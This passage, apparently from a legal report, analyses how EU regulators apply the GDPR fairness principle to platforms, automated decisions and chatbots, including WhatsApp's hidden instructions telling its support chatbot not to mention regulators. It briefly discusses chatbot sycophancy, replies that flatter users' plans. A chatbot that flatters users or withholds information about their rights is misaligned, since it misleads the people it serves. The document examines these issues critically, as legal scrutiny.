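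One block covered people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. The AI was to tell them that WhatsApp would eventually delete the account automatically, which can take up to a year in the United States. The same block included the instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another block applied when a user mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit. The AI was then to suggest a qualified legal professional and not refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought them up.

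According to Saltman, WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug. The company said it did not want the chatbot to give legal advice. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the label near the hidden text included the letters "LLM", which supports the claim that the text was meant for a chatbot. WhatsApp removed the text between 15 and 18 October.

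It is reasonable not to want a chatbot to interpret the law, because a wrong answer could make someone lose a case, but telling a person that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. WhatsApp's own European privacy policy does so. Under Article 12(4) of the GDPR, a controller that does not act on a request, such as one to erase data, must tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority. If a locked-out user's message counted as such a request and WhatsApp did not act on it, the company had to provide the information that it told its chatbot to leave out.

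It is less certain that this was deception. The instructions did not tell the chatbot to say anything false, and people could find their rights in the privacy policy. Still, a user who asks for help and hears only that he must wait may conclude that he has no other option, which fits the EDPB's idea of misleading processing. This could happen even if he was not vulnerable and the chatbot did not flatter him. The same instructions applied to everyone, so a comparison of groups would probably have found no difference between them.

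Saltman documents only what the chatbot was supposed to do. A chatbot does not always follow its instructions, so a regulator would need records of its conversations with locked-out users. Ireland's DPC, WhatsApp's lead authority in the EU, has the power to demand them.

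## How regulators applied fairness to online platforms and automated decisions

In December 2022, the EDPB adopted binding decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In the Facebook case, it found that Meta had treated users unfairly. That dispute was over behavioural advertising, which uses records of what people do online to choose the adverts they see. The EDPB (2022) described the Instagram case as also mainly about advertising, and the WhatsApp case as mainly about whether the processing was lawful.

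### Facebook's terms of service

People had to accept Facebook's terms of service to use it. Facebook treated this as a contract and argued that it could not provide the promised service without behavioural advertising. The EDPB's *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022) addressed whether performing a contract, one of the lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, could justify this advertising.

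Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2023), which led the case, found that Facebook had broken the transparency rules. A user could follow links from the data policy to a page about legal bases, then to the terms of service, and back to the data policy without learning which of her data Facebook used for which purpose, or on what legal basis. Facebook argued that it had to state its purposes and its legal bases, but did not have to connect them.

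The EDPB required the DPC to add findings that the contract did not justify the advertising and that Facebook had breached the principle of fairness. Italy's Garante had asked for the fairness finding, and the EDPB based it on several elements from its 2020 guidelines. One was "expectation", for which it cited a poll of 1,000 Facebook users in which only 1.6% to 2.5% understood that accepting the terms meant entering a contract. It also held that the processing was not "ethical and truthful", because users could not tell what Facebook was doing with their data and so could not properly exercise their rights.

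The EDPB then considered the balance of power between Facebook and its users. It found that Facebook knew far more than its users did, and that users faced a "take it or leave it" choice. They had no alternative service on the market and could not refuse one use of their data while accepting the rest.

The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people could name the legal basis for anything a company does with their data, and someone who did not notice the contract may still have expected the adverts.

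Most of the fairness reasoning relies on facts that already supported the other findings. The EDPB wrote that the transparency breach "should extend to the principle of fairness too". The fairness reasoning added the imbalance of power, since the transparency rules apply whether or not a user could go elsewhere. But the EDPB mentioned the imbalance as further support for a conclusion it had already reached, so the decision does not settle whether a take-it-or-leave-it choice would be unfair if the company explained it honestly.

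Fairness also added little to the remedy. The DPC gave Meta three months to explain its processing properly and to bring the advertising within Article 6, for instance by finding another legal basis. Neither requirement directly addressed the imbalance, but the EDPB also told the DPC to consider a fine for unfairness. The DPC's fines totalled €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, according to the EDPB's *Ireland* (2023).

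### Two pop-ups on TikTok

Binding Decision 2/2023, on TikTok, is the only binding decision listed on the EDPB's topic page *Fairness*. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened the case in September 2021 to examine how TikTok handled children's data in the last five months of 2020. Its draft decision listed breaches of seven provisions, but fairness was not among them. The DPC's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* records that the Berlin authority, acting for itself and the Baden-Württemberg authority, objected and asked for a fairness finding on dark patterns.

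The objection concerned two pop-ups that TikTok showed to users aged 13 to 17. One appeared at registration and had two buttons, "Go Private" and "Skip". A child who chose "Skip" got a public account, which anyone could view. Skipping also affected other settings, so by default any registered user, including adults, could comment on the child's videos.

The other pop-up appeared when a child with a public account was about to publish a video. It offered "Cancel" and "Post Now", but no option to post privately. The EDPB (2023) explained that a child who wanted to keep the video private had to cancel, look for the privacy settings and switch the whole account to private.

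The EDPB decided that neither pop-up presented the options neutrally. Morgan and Tassi, in *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*, describe the details it considered:

- "Skip" made the choice of a private account seem unimportant, as if it were only a step in the registration process.
- "Skip" and "Post Now" were on the right of the screen, where users are accustomed to clicking to continue.
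- "Post Now" was black, while "Cancel" was light grey.

The EDPB added that the pop-ups did not make the consequences clear, especially to a child, and that TikTok had made the more private option harder to choose. It required the DPC to find a breach of fairness and to order TikTok to remove such designs.

The EDPB objected to the way TikTok's design steered children towards a choice that exposed them. The design choices involved no false statements, and the registration pop-up even told children that only approved followers could see a private account.

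### Unfair without breaching the transparency principle

In its full decision, *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) separately examined what TikTok had told children about who could see their posts. It found that words such as "anyone" and "everyone" were ambiguous. A child might think they meant everyone on TikTok, when people without an account could also watch public videos on the website. Even a child who read the privacy policy carefully could not have found this out.

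TikTok relied on an expert report by Alice Marwick, who argued that young people understand "anyone" to include strangers. The report also cited a European survey in which 79% of children said they knew how to change their privacy settings. The DPC accepted that children care about privacy, but pointed out that in the same survey the share of children who could judge whether online information was reliable ranged from 36% to 75% by country. The GDPR gives children special protection because they may be less aware of risks, so the DPC did not think the competence of many children excused TikTok's failure to inform the rest.

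TikTok also argued that children would know what to expect from a global community where people create and share videos. The DPC rejected this too, because knowing the platform's purpose would not stop strangers from contacting a child through public comments. Both arguments concerned other breaches, not the fairness finding, but the DPC's rejection of them shows that a company cannot easily use its users' familiarity with a product to excuse the risks.

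The DPC concluded that TikTok had broken specific transparency rules in Articles 12 and 13, but did not think the failures were extensive enough to breach the broader principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a). TikTok still breached the principle of fairness, which is hard to explain if fairness and transparency are the same principle.

The narrow reading doesn't fully explain the EDPB's complaint against TikTok. TikTok did break some transparency rules, and the complaint was partly about unclear consequences. But TikTok could have explained the consequences perfectly and still used the colour and position of the black button to steer children towards it.

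The case also shows that a fairness finding about design may need little evidence. The EDPB inferred the effect on children from the wording and layout of the pop-ups. By contrast, it had "serious doubts" that TikTok's age check worked, which relied on children giving their true date of birth, but could not find a breach of Article 25. That article requires a company's measures to take account of the state of the art, and the EDPB did not know enough about the technology available in 2020.

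### A fine of €345 million, but not for unfairness

TikTok's fine is easy to mistake for a penalty for manipulative design. Morgan and Tassi break it down by breach:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Making children's accounts public by default | €100 million |
| Letting another user with unverified family ties loosen a child's message settings | €65 million |
| Failing to explain clearly who could see children's posts | €180 million |
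| Unfair design of the two pop-ups | None |

The Berlin authority had asked for a fine for unfairness. The EDPB instead chose an order that gave TikTok three months to bring any continuing practices into compliance. TikTok had already changed many of the features, so the finding probably matters more to other companies that use similar buttons. TikTok said it "respectfully disagreed" with the level of the fine, according to the Irish Examiner's *TikTok fined €345m by Irish watchdog over how it processed children's data*. It appealed against the DPC's decision in the Irish High Court and challenged the EDPB's decision separately in the EU courts.

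Morgan and Tassi, lawyers at Bird & Bird, criticise the EDPB for using fairness to "bolt on" extra breaches at the end of a case. Their criticism has some merit, because a company can spend two years answering questions about default settings and then lose on a broader principle that was not in the draft decision. But the DPC had itself remarked that "Skip" trivialised the choice, so the EDPB was giving a different legal description to facts already in the case.

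### Nudging people towards profiling

In September 2026, the EDPB applied similar reasoning to recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees. It did so in the context of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 25 of that Act bans deceptive design but does not apply to practices the GDPR covers, so the GDPR's fairness principle still matters whenever a misleading button affects personal data.

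Very large platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled version. While a user has the version without profiling switched on, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile them.

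This last point goes further than the TikTok decision. A platform could offer two identical buttons and still keep profiling a user who had said no. She would see different videos, but the company would know just as much about her. Platforms can use the guidelines to see what data protection authorities are likely to look for.

The EDPB also thinks showing someone particular content could sometimes count as a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, especially if the consequences are serious. So far, authorities have used Article 22 mostly in more familiar disputes, such as those about work.

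### Italian riders and the algorithms that rank them

Foodinho, an Italian company in the Glovo group, delivers food through an app. Its "excellence system" gave each rider a score, and riders with better scores had priority when booking time slots. According to the journalist Hodge, the scoring formula could reward or penalise riders for how many jobs they accepted, rejected and completed on time. Another system, Jarvis, allocated orders.

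In June 2021, the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It could act without a lead authority in another country because the processing substantially affected only riders in Italy, and Spain's authority had agreed to this. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* includes a finding that Foodinho breached fairness by not telling riders enough about how it used their data. It reasoned that an employer's duty to inform its workers reflects the general principle of fairness. As in the Facebook case, the fairness finding overlapped almost entirely with transparency.

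The Garante dealt with the algorithms mainly under Article 22. It accepted that Foodinho could make automated decisions, because they were necessary for its contracts with riders. But Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. Foodinho had not put suitable safeguards in place. It had also failed to carry out an impact assessment, although its system could exclude some riders from work.

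News reports went further than the Garante's summary. Hodge wrote that the Garante had found the rating system "biased", and Euronews (2021) reported that Foodinho had to change its algorithms to avoid discrimination. The summary contains no comparison between groups of riders and lists no finding that the system had discriminated against any group. The breaches it does list do not require such evidence, since the lack of an appeal procedure, for example, applied to all riders.

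Statistics played a role only in the remedy. The Garante ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate, and to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings from customers and retailers. The company must repeat the check for discriminatory use whenever it changes how the algorithm uses those ratings. The summary does not specify which groups to compare or what gap between them would be too large.

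Such a check could reveal real problems. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 male riders (30%) get first choice of time slots, but only 15 of 100 female riders (15%) do. A penalty for rejected orders could explain the gap if women reject evening orders more often because they have children at home. The gap would justify an investigation, but it would not settle whether the penalty was discriminatory.

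The Garante also fined Deliveroo's Italian business €2.5 million. According to JD Supra, the company had collected too much data about its riders and had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts. JD Supra lists transparency and lawfulness among the principles that Deliveroo breached, but not fairness.

The Garante had already fined Foodinho once when it investigated the company again. According to ID Tech, the new investigation came after Foodinho deactivated a rider's account following a fatal road accident in 2022, and after IT experts reported their own findings. In November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound (2024), the EU agency for living and working conditions, notes that Foodinho sent riders standardised messages when it blocked or deactivated their accounts. The digital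 rights group EDRi, in *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*, emphasises breaches of Article 22, including dismissals without a way to appeal.

The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists Article 5(1)(a) among the provisions in the 2024 decision, but the breach could have concerned lawfulness or transparency rather than fairness.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine over automated decisions. The fine did not depend on the general principle of fairness. Only Meta's €1.2 billion fine for transferring data to the United States is larger under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

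The case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, through a human rights association. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

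According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts were automated because no human took part in them. They also affected drivers significantly, since blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives Articles 22 and 13 as the legal grounds for the fine. Uber breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

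Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. There was no final court decision when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and responds to the Article 22 finding by saying that its policies include human review. The appeal may therefore depend partly on what Uber's staff actually did before a driver lost access.

Fairness would have been a harder ground to apply. Uber has good reasons to act quickly against fraud, so the authority would have had to weigh passengers' interests against drivers' lost income. It might also have had to consider what drivers could reasonably expect when they joined. Under Article 22, it could concentrate on whether a human was involved and how seriously the decision affected the driver. Both questions can still require judgement, but a company can prepare for them more easily than for a general duty to be fair.

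Human review under the specific rule may not prevent discrimination. If passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents, those drivers might lose their accounts more often even if a trained Uber employee reviewed every deactivation, because the employee would be looking at the same ratings. The Garante's order to test Foodinho's ratings for discrimination addresses this risk more directly.

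### WhatsApp's route to the EU courts

In both the Facebook and TikTok cases, the EDPB required the DPC to find a breach of fairness. Until 2026, it was unclear whether a company could challenge such an instruction directly in the EU courts.

The question arose in an earlier case about WhatsApp's privacy information. In 2021, the EDPB ordered the DPC to find additional breaches and reconsider its fines, and the DPC then fined WhatsApp €225 million. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision. In December 2022, the court refused to hear the case because it regarded the EDPB's decision as only a step towards the DPC's, which WhatsApp could challenge before an Irish court.

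The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned this ruling on 10 February 2026. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), it held that a company can challenge a binding decision of the EDPB because the decision is the EDPB's final position and binds the national authorities. The decision against WhatsApp also concerned the company directly, because the DPC had no discretion to change the result. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

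A company can now sue the EDPB in the EU courts while challenging the final decision in a national court, as WhatsApp is doing in Ireland. If the Irish court refers a question to the Court of Justice, the Court can pause that case until the General Court rules, according to the National Law Review.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects this to be the first time the General Court examines the merits of an EDPB binding decision. Seven similar actions were pending when the Court of Justice ruled. LexisNexis expected the ruling to clear the way for challenges by Meta and TikTok (*EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court*, 2026).

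### Has an EU court said what fairness means?

No EU court appears to have ruled on the meaning of fairness in the GDPR since the Meta and TikTok decisions. The closest case was a dispute between regulators, in which the DPC challenged parts of three EDPB decisions on Meta and the General Court rejected its case. The Brussels Times' *Personal data* describes a ruling on the EDPB's power to require a lead authority to investigate further when there are gaps in that authority's work. The judges did not have to decide what makes processing unfair.

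Companies that favour the narrow reading can draw some support from *Bara* (2015), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR. The Court of Justice held that fair processing required a public body to tell people when it passed their data to another public body. The Court thus treated openness as part of fairness, but it did not say that fairness is limited to openness.

WhatsApp's case may not settle the matter. Wilson Sonsini highlights the issues of whether a certain kind of scrambled data is still personal data, whether WhatsApp breached the transparency rules, and whether the fine was justified. TikTok's challenge is more likely to settle it, because the two pop-ups were the only conduct for which the EDPB required a new finding of infringement. If TikTok won on this point, the fines would not automatically be overturned, since the DPC imposed none of them for unfairness. If the EDPB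 won, regulators would have a court's support for treating manipulative design as unfair even when every statement on the screen is true.

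## How regulators have applied fairness to chatbots and their training

In the spring of 2023, data protection authorities in several EU countries opened investigations into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce's May 2024 report has a short passage on fairness, which is mostly about who is responsible for the personal data that people type into a chatbot.

### Terms that make users responsible

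The taskforce started from the EDPB's definition of unfair processing and mainly concluded that a company should not pass the risks of its business on to data subjects. Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, quote its example of a clause in the terms and conditions that makes users responsible for their own chat inputs. A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people "will sooner or later input personal data". If the model is trained on this data and repeats it to a stranger, OpenAI remains responsible and should not argue that it had prohibited users from entering it.

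This helps the sister in the running example, who never agreed to anything. Even if the terms prohibited the man from mentioning other people, the company could not use that clause to avoid responsibility for what it did with his remarks about her.

Moerel and Storm, two lawyers at Morrison Foerster, use the passage to argue against a position that Hamburg's data protection authority took two months later. Hamburg argued that a language model stores no personal data, so the organisation that deploys a chatbot, rather than the company that provides the model, should handle people's requests about inputs and outputs. That works when a bank deploys the chatbot. But a consumer who uses one directly might count as the controller for her own prompts. The GDPR's household exemption would usually free her from any duties and Hamburg's view would free the provider, so nobody would have to answer a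 request from a person she had written about.

European regulators closed a similar gap for social networks in 2009 by treating the network as a controller, and Moerel and Storm want the same for chatbots. Their conclusion is sound, though it rests more on the definition of a controller than on fairness. As they point out, a chatbot's users decide little except whether to use it. Under the fairness principle, the company cannot change this by contract.

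A company might add another clause saying that the chatbot's replies are not advice and that users rely on them at their own risk. The taskforce's passage does not clearly cover such a clause, because it deals with responsibility for complying with the GDPR, not with losses from a bad suggestion. The clause would be no defence if a flattering reply breached the duty of fairness for some other reason, but a regulator would first have to establish the breach.

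The taskforce also wanted companies to tell users that a chatbot's text "may be biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. That warning is useful to someone checking a date, but less useful to someone whose plan the chatbot has flattered as brave, since nothing in that reply is made up. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies influenced people just as much when they knew the text came from an AI.

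These were preliminary views. OpenAI had described how it meant to deal with the problems, but the taskforce had not yet examined its measures.

### Expectations as part of the legal basis

In September 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. One paragraph of the opinion mentions fairness directly, describing it as "closely related to the principle of transparency" and repeating the familiar four defects.

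The opinion discusses reasonable expectations at much greater length, but under legitimate interests, the legal basis that AI developers often rely on. A controller that uses this basis must meet three conditions. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way of achieving the purpose. Third, the interests and rights of the data subjects must not outweigh the controller's interest. The data subjects' expectations matter in assessing this third condition.

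So the same facts can lead to different breaches. Using data in ways that people would not reasonably expect is unfair under the ICO's formula, whatever the legal basis. Under the opinion, such use may leave the controller without a legal basis, in which case an authority would record a breach of lawfulness. This may be one reason authorities seldom mention fairness in decisions about chatbots, even when they have considered what users expected.

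The EDPB also limits how far a company can shape expectations by disclosure. Meeting the GDPR's information requirements is not enough to show that people could expect the processing, and neither is a passage in a privacy policy. Leaving information out, on the other hand, can count against the company. For training, authorities should also consider:

- whether the data was public, and whether the people concerned even know that it is online
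- what relationship they have with the controller, if any
- the source of the data and the privacy settings it offered
- what else the model might be used for.

For a chatbot already in use, the EDPB suggests asking whether people knew they were supplying data so that the model could adjust its responses to them, and whether the data changes only their own service or everyone's. The man in the running example knew about the memory feature, which helps the company on the first question, but this does not show that he expected what he confided to be used to improve the product for other customers.

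A regulator could not tell helpful adjustment from exploitation by answering these two questions alone. It would also need the rest of the balancing test, in particular the effects on him. The EDPB mentions financial interests and risks to mental health, such as those from recommending inappropriate content to vulnerable people.

### Where the EDPB mentions manipulation

The opinion mentions manipulation where it discusses consequences. When authorities estimate how likely a harm is, they may check whether the company has controls that limit harmful uses of a general-purpose model. The EDPB's examples of harmful uses are deepfakes, chatbots used for disinformation or fraud, and "manipulative AI/AI agents", especially ones that seem human or give misleading information.

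Most of these examples involve someone misusing a model against other people. Sycophancy usually arises differently, because the company's own training can produce it without anyone intending harm. But the reference to agents that seem human is broad enough to include a companion app, and it gives an authority a reason to ask what the company did to prevent manipulation. The EDPB does not go as far as treating a manipulative reply as unfair processing in itself.

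A legitimate interest must be lawful, and in a footnote the EDPB cites the AI Act's ban on manipulative practices as one of the laws that can make an interest unlawful. A company whose purpose falls under that ban would therefore fail the first step of the legitimate interest test, and nobody would need to weigh its users' expectations.

The EDPB also considers unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, another business that deploys it should have appropriately checked how the developer built it. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether later use is lawful, although the GDPR still applies to what users type. Authorities must judge anonymity case by case. The EDPB rejected the idea that every model trained on personal data is anonymous, so Hamburg's view cannot serve as a general rule.

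This part of the opinion covers only training without a legal basis. Suppose a company lawfully collects its users' thumbs-up ratings and trains on them, producing an anonymous model that flatters people. The opinion does not explain what should happen to the model if that use of the ratings was unfair. The company would still owe a duty of fairness to each person whose messages the model later processes, and a regulator would probably have to begin with that duty.

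### Posts that companies collect from the web

Developers also train chatbots on text from people who have never used one. They copy this text from websites with automated tools, a practice called web scraping. In July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. It took comments until 30 October, so the wording may still change.

The draft lists fairness among the requirements that scraping can make hard to meet. It has separate headings for lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, data minimisation and accuracy, but not for fairness. Like the 2024 opinion, it discusses expectations as part of the balancing test for legitimate interests.

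The EDPB accepts that people may now be aware that others can collect and reuse what they publish, but not that they expect this everywhere and for every purpose. It gives two examples. A person who uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen can reasonably expect developers to train models on her data. She cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks automated tools and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data.

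The examples are clear and would be easy for a developer to apply, but in both the result depends heavily on what the platform decided. Two people could publish the same story about their divorce with the same hopes for its privacy, and only one would have a reasonable expectation that developers would not scrape it. That makes sense if expectations are a legal standard tied to context. It also means that a platform can lower its users' protection by announcing that scraping may happen, a circularity that affects the expectation test generally.

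The draft partly protects people like the sister through a rule of thumb that people are more likely to expect reuse of data that they "themselves" made visible to everyone. If the man had written about her on a public blog, she would not have made the data public herself. Neither example deals with old posts. Someone who described an illness on a forum in 2009 could hardly have foreseen a chatbot, but a developer who scrapes the page today might argue that people now know about the practice.

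Expectations are not always decisive. In another of the EDPB's examples, a developer that collects publicly available voice recordings and builds a voice generator without any measures against misuse cannot rely on legitimate interests. A developer of a text model has a better case if it uses only freely accessible sources, takes steps to stop the model from repeating personal data, and makes it practical for people to exercise their rights.

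### What Italy fined OpenAI and Replika for

Three decisions show which failings authorities have acted on.

| Decision | Breaches | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against OpenAI, November 2024 | No adequate legal basis for training; poor information; failure to report a data breach properly; no age checks | €15 million fine and a public information campaign |
| Italy against Replika's maker, 2025 | No proper legal basis; inadequate privacy policy; ineffective age checks | €5 million fine |
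| Belgium against a chatbot app, November 2026 | No explicit consent to train on sensitive data; poor information | Reprimand and an order, with daily penalties for delay |

The Garante adopted its decision against OpenAI on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in print and online. The Garante had never used its power to order such a campaign before.

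The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court did not publish its reasons at once, so it was unclear at first whether it had rejected the findings against OpenAI or only the size of the fine. Christakis, writing the day after the ruling in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), describes the breaches as difficult to contest. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had identified no adequate legal basis and had no way of checking users' ages. The Garante said at the time that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons.

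Christakis questioned the size of the fine, which was three-quarters of the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company known for mass biometric surveillance. The comparison has some merit, but ChatGPT had far more users, and a fine also has to be large enough to matter to the company that pays it.

The Replika case is more relevant to manipulation, because people use the companion app for friendship and emotional support. In February 2023, the Garante ordered its American maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, partly because Luka presented the app as able to improve a user's mood.

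By the time the Garante fined Luka, it had recast those worries as more conventional breaches. Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It claimed to exclude minors but had no effective way of keeping them out. The age checks have some connection with emotional influence, since they were meant to keep children away from a product that might harm them. But the Garante did not fine Luka for the way Replika talked to lonely adults. An app with a clear privacy policy and reliable age checks could have sent the same messages and avoided those findings.

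### Belgium's distinction between ordinary and sensitive chats

On 17 November 2026, Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published a decision about an app that lets people create personalised chatbots. *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD* gives the outcome, an order to comply with the GDPR, without naming the company. The complainants had argued that the company lacked a legal basis for training and running its chatbots on users' personal data.

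The authority separated ordinary conversations from those containing special category data, which includes anything that lets someone infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religious beliefs.

The authority found that the company could rely on its legitimate interests to train on ordinary conversations. It accepted that the training was legitimate and necessary because it made the chatbots' answers more coherent and relevant. It also found that people who use a chatbot can reasonably expect such training, and that the company had several safeguards for their rights.

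Using sensitive conversations required the users' explicit consent, which the company did not have. The authority also found that the company had not been open enough about how it used sensitive or ordinary conversations to run or train the chatbot. The company updated its privacy policy on ordinary data during the case.

The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to correct its training on sensitive data and what it tells users about that training. After that, the company must pay €1,000 a day for each of the two breaches it has not corrected. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

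Reasonable expectations helped the company in this case. The Autorité de protection des données decided that users could expect training even though the company had not told them enough about it. The expectation must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from general knowledge of how chatbots work. The survey evidence for that assumption is mixed. Most of the British users had thought of the possibility, but many of the Americans were unaware of the practice.

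An authority can apply a legal standard before the surveys produce consistent results. Still, the decision shows that the fact that a practice is common can help to justify it. Article 9 of the GDPR set the limit here, because it does not allow a user's expectations to replace explicit consent.

The distinction will be hard to apply because the same conversation often contains both kinds of data. The man's savings are not special category data, even if he considers them private. His remark that he is miserable at work could be an ordinary complaint or a sign of depression.

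A company could try to filter out sensitive messages before training, but to find the ones that suggest an illness, it has to check everyone's messages for signs of illness. Similarly, a bank that tests its model for ethnic bias needs to know or guess its customers' ethnicity. Asking every user for explicit consent is simpler, but if someone refused, the company would still have to either find and remove their sensitive messages or leave out all their conversations.

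Belgium's rule for chatbots is stricter than the EDPB's draft rule for scraping. The EDPB thinks a developer who takes measures to avoid sensitive data may sometimes be excused for collecting a small amount by accident. The difference is reasonable because a scraper usually has no contact with the people whose posts it copies, whereas a chatbot company can ask its users directly.

### Supervision before launch

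Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies under the one-stop-shop. Much of its work on AI happens outside formal investigations. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2025, describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new products with DPC staff, who try to change the design before any processing begins.

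AI accounts for 25% of the contacts that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has with controllers, and generative AI accounts for 79% of those, or about a fifth of all contacts, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. In 2025, the DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements, of which 498 were about multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*.

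Regulators' interventions have sometimes led to modest changes. After the DPC raised concerns about a chatbot run by the online marketplace Etsy, the company added a link to its help centre and a statement about how long it keeps data. The DPC's report has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. It has no chapter on fairness, though several of these subjects overlap with it.

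A much larger intervention became public on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages and emails that their AI agents could read. An agent is a system that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering email, and may need access to that person's accounts. The Data Protection Commission told the companies that such training would breach the GDPR. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), they have promised not to train on private communications.

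The DPC was especially concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent. If a man connected an agent to his email, it could read everything his sister had sent him. She would probably not know that the agent existed, and she could not refuse to let it read her messages. The Belgian authority, by contrast, could assume that people who talk to a chatbot know they are using one.

The statement does not mention fairness or reasonable expectations, although both would be relevant. It also does not name the companies or the GDPR article they would have breached. A smaller company could not tell from it whether it may train on messages if everyone involved consents.

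The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of having their data used for training. An opt-out is a weaker safeguard than a promise not to train on their data at all, since few of the British users surveyed by Malki and colleagues had opted out.

Companies can also use what people confide in chatbots to personalise advertising. On 1 October 2026, Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen (2026), warned of the data protection risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots. A company that shows adverts in its chatbot may earn more if users disclose more. If the man saw a loan offer just after writing that his savings were not enough, he might reasonably wonder whether the conversation had been steered towards it. The EDPB's element of non-exploitation would be easier to apply here than to simple flattery, because the company would have a financial reason to use his weakness.

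### Has guidance outrun enforcement?

Christakis thinks European authorities have written a great deal about generative AI and enforced very little. According to the account in the Cross-Border Data Forum, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states looked into ChatGPT in 2023. Shortly after Italy's authority fined OpenAI, a representative of another authority said its own decision on the company was ready and would be published very soon. By March 2026, no authority outside Italy had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, and the Court of Rome had just annulled the Italian one.

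One explanation is procedural. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which brought it under the one-stop-shop. The taskforce noted that national authorities should transfer pending cases to the lead authority if the infringement was continuing. Christakis suspects that this absorbed or froze several investigations. Another possible explanation is that regulators have become afraid of harming innovation, but Christakis only suspects this and offers no direct evidence.

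Courts are also examining fines more closely. In the same week as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine over targeted advertising. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault and whether the fine was proportionate. The regulator can reconsider the case. The ruling gives authorities a reason to prepare their decisions more carefully, which probably also makes them slower.

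The criticism is strongest for the launch of ChatGPT, where the record is as sparse as Christakis describes. It applies less well to chatbots in general, because Italy also fined Replika's maker over a generative AI product from the same period, and the Belgian decision came eight months after the article. Even counting these two, decisions are few compared with the amount of guidance, and neither establishes what fairness requires of a chatbot's replies.

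Christakis also credits authorities with what they achieved without a lasting fine. After the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. In June 2024, the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical measures to protect personal data.

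In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on the public posts of EU users. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. Italy has also kept its ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

These results changed products that very many people use, and most came faster than a fine would have. The promises about private messages are perhaps a better example, because the DPC obtained them before the training took place. Training is hard to undo, so preventing it is worth more than a penalty several years later.

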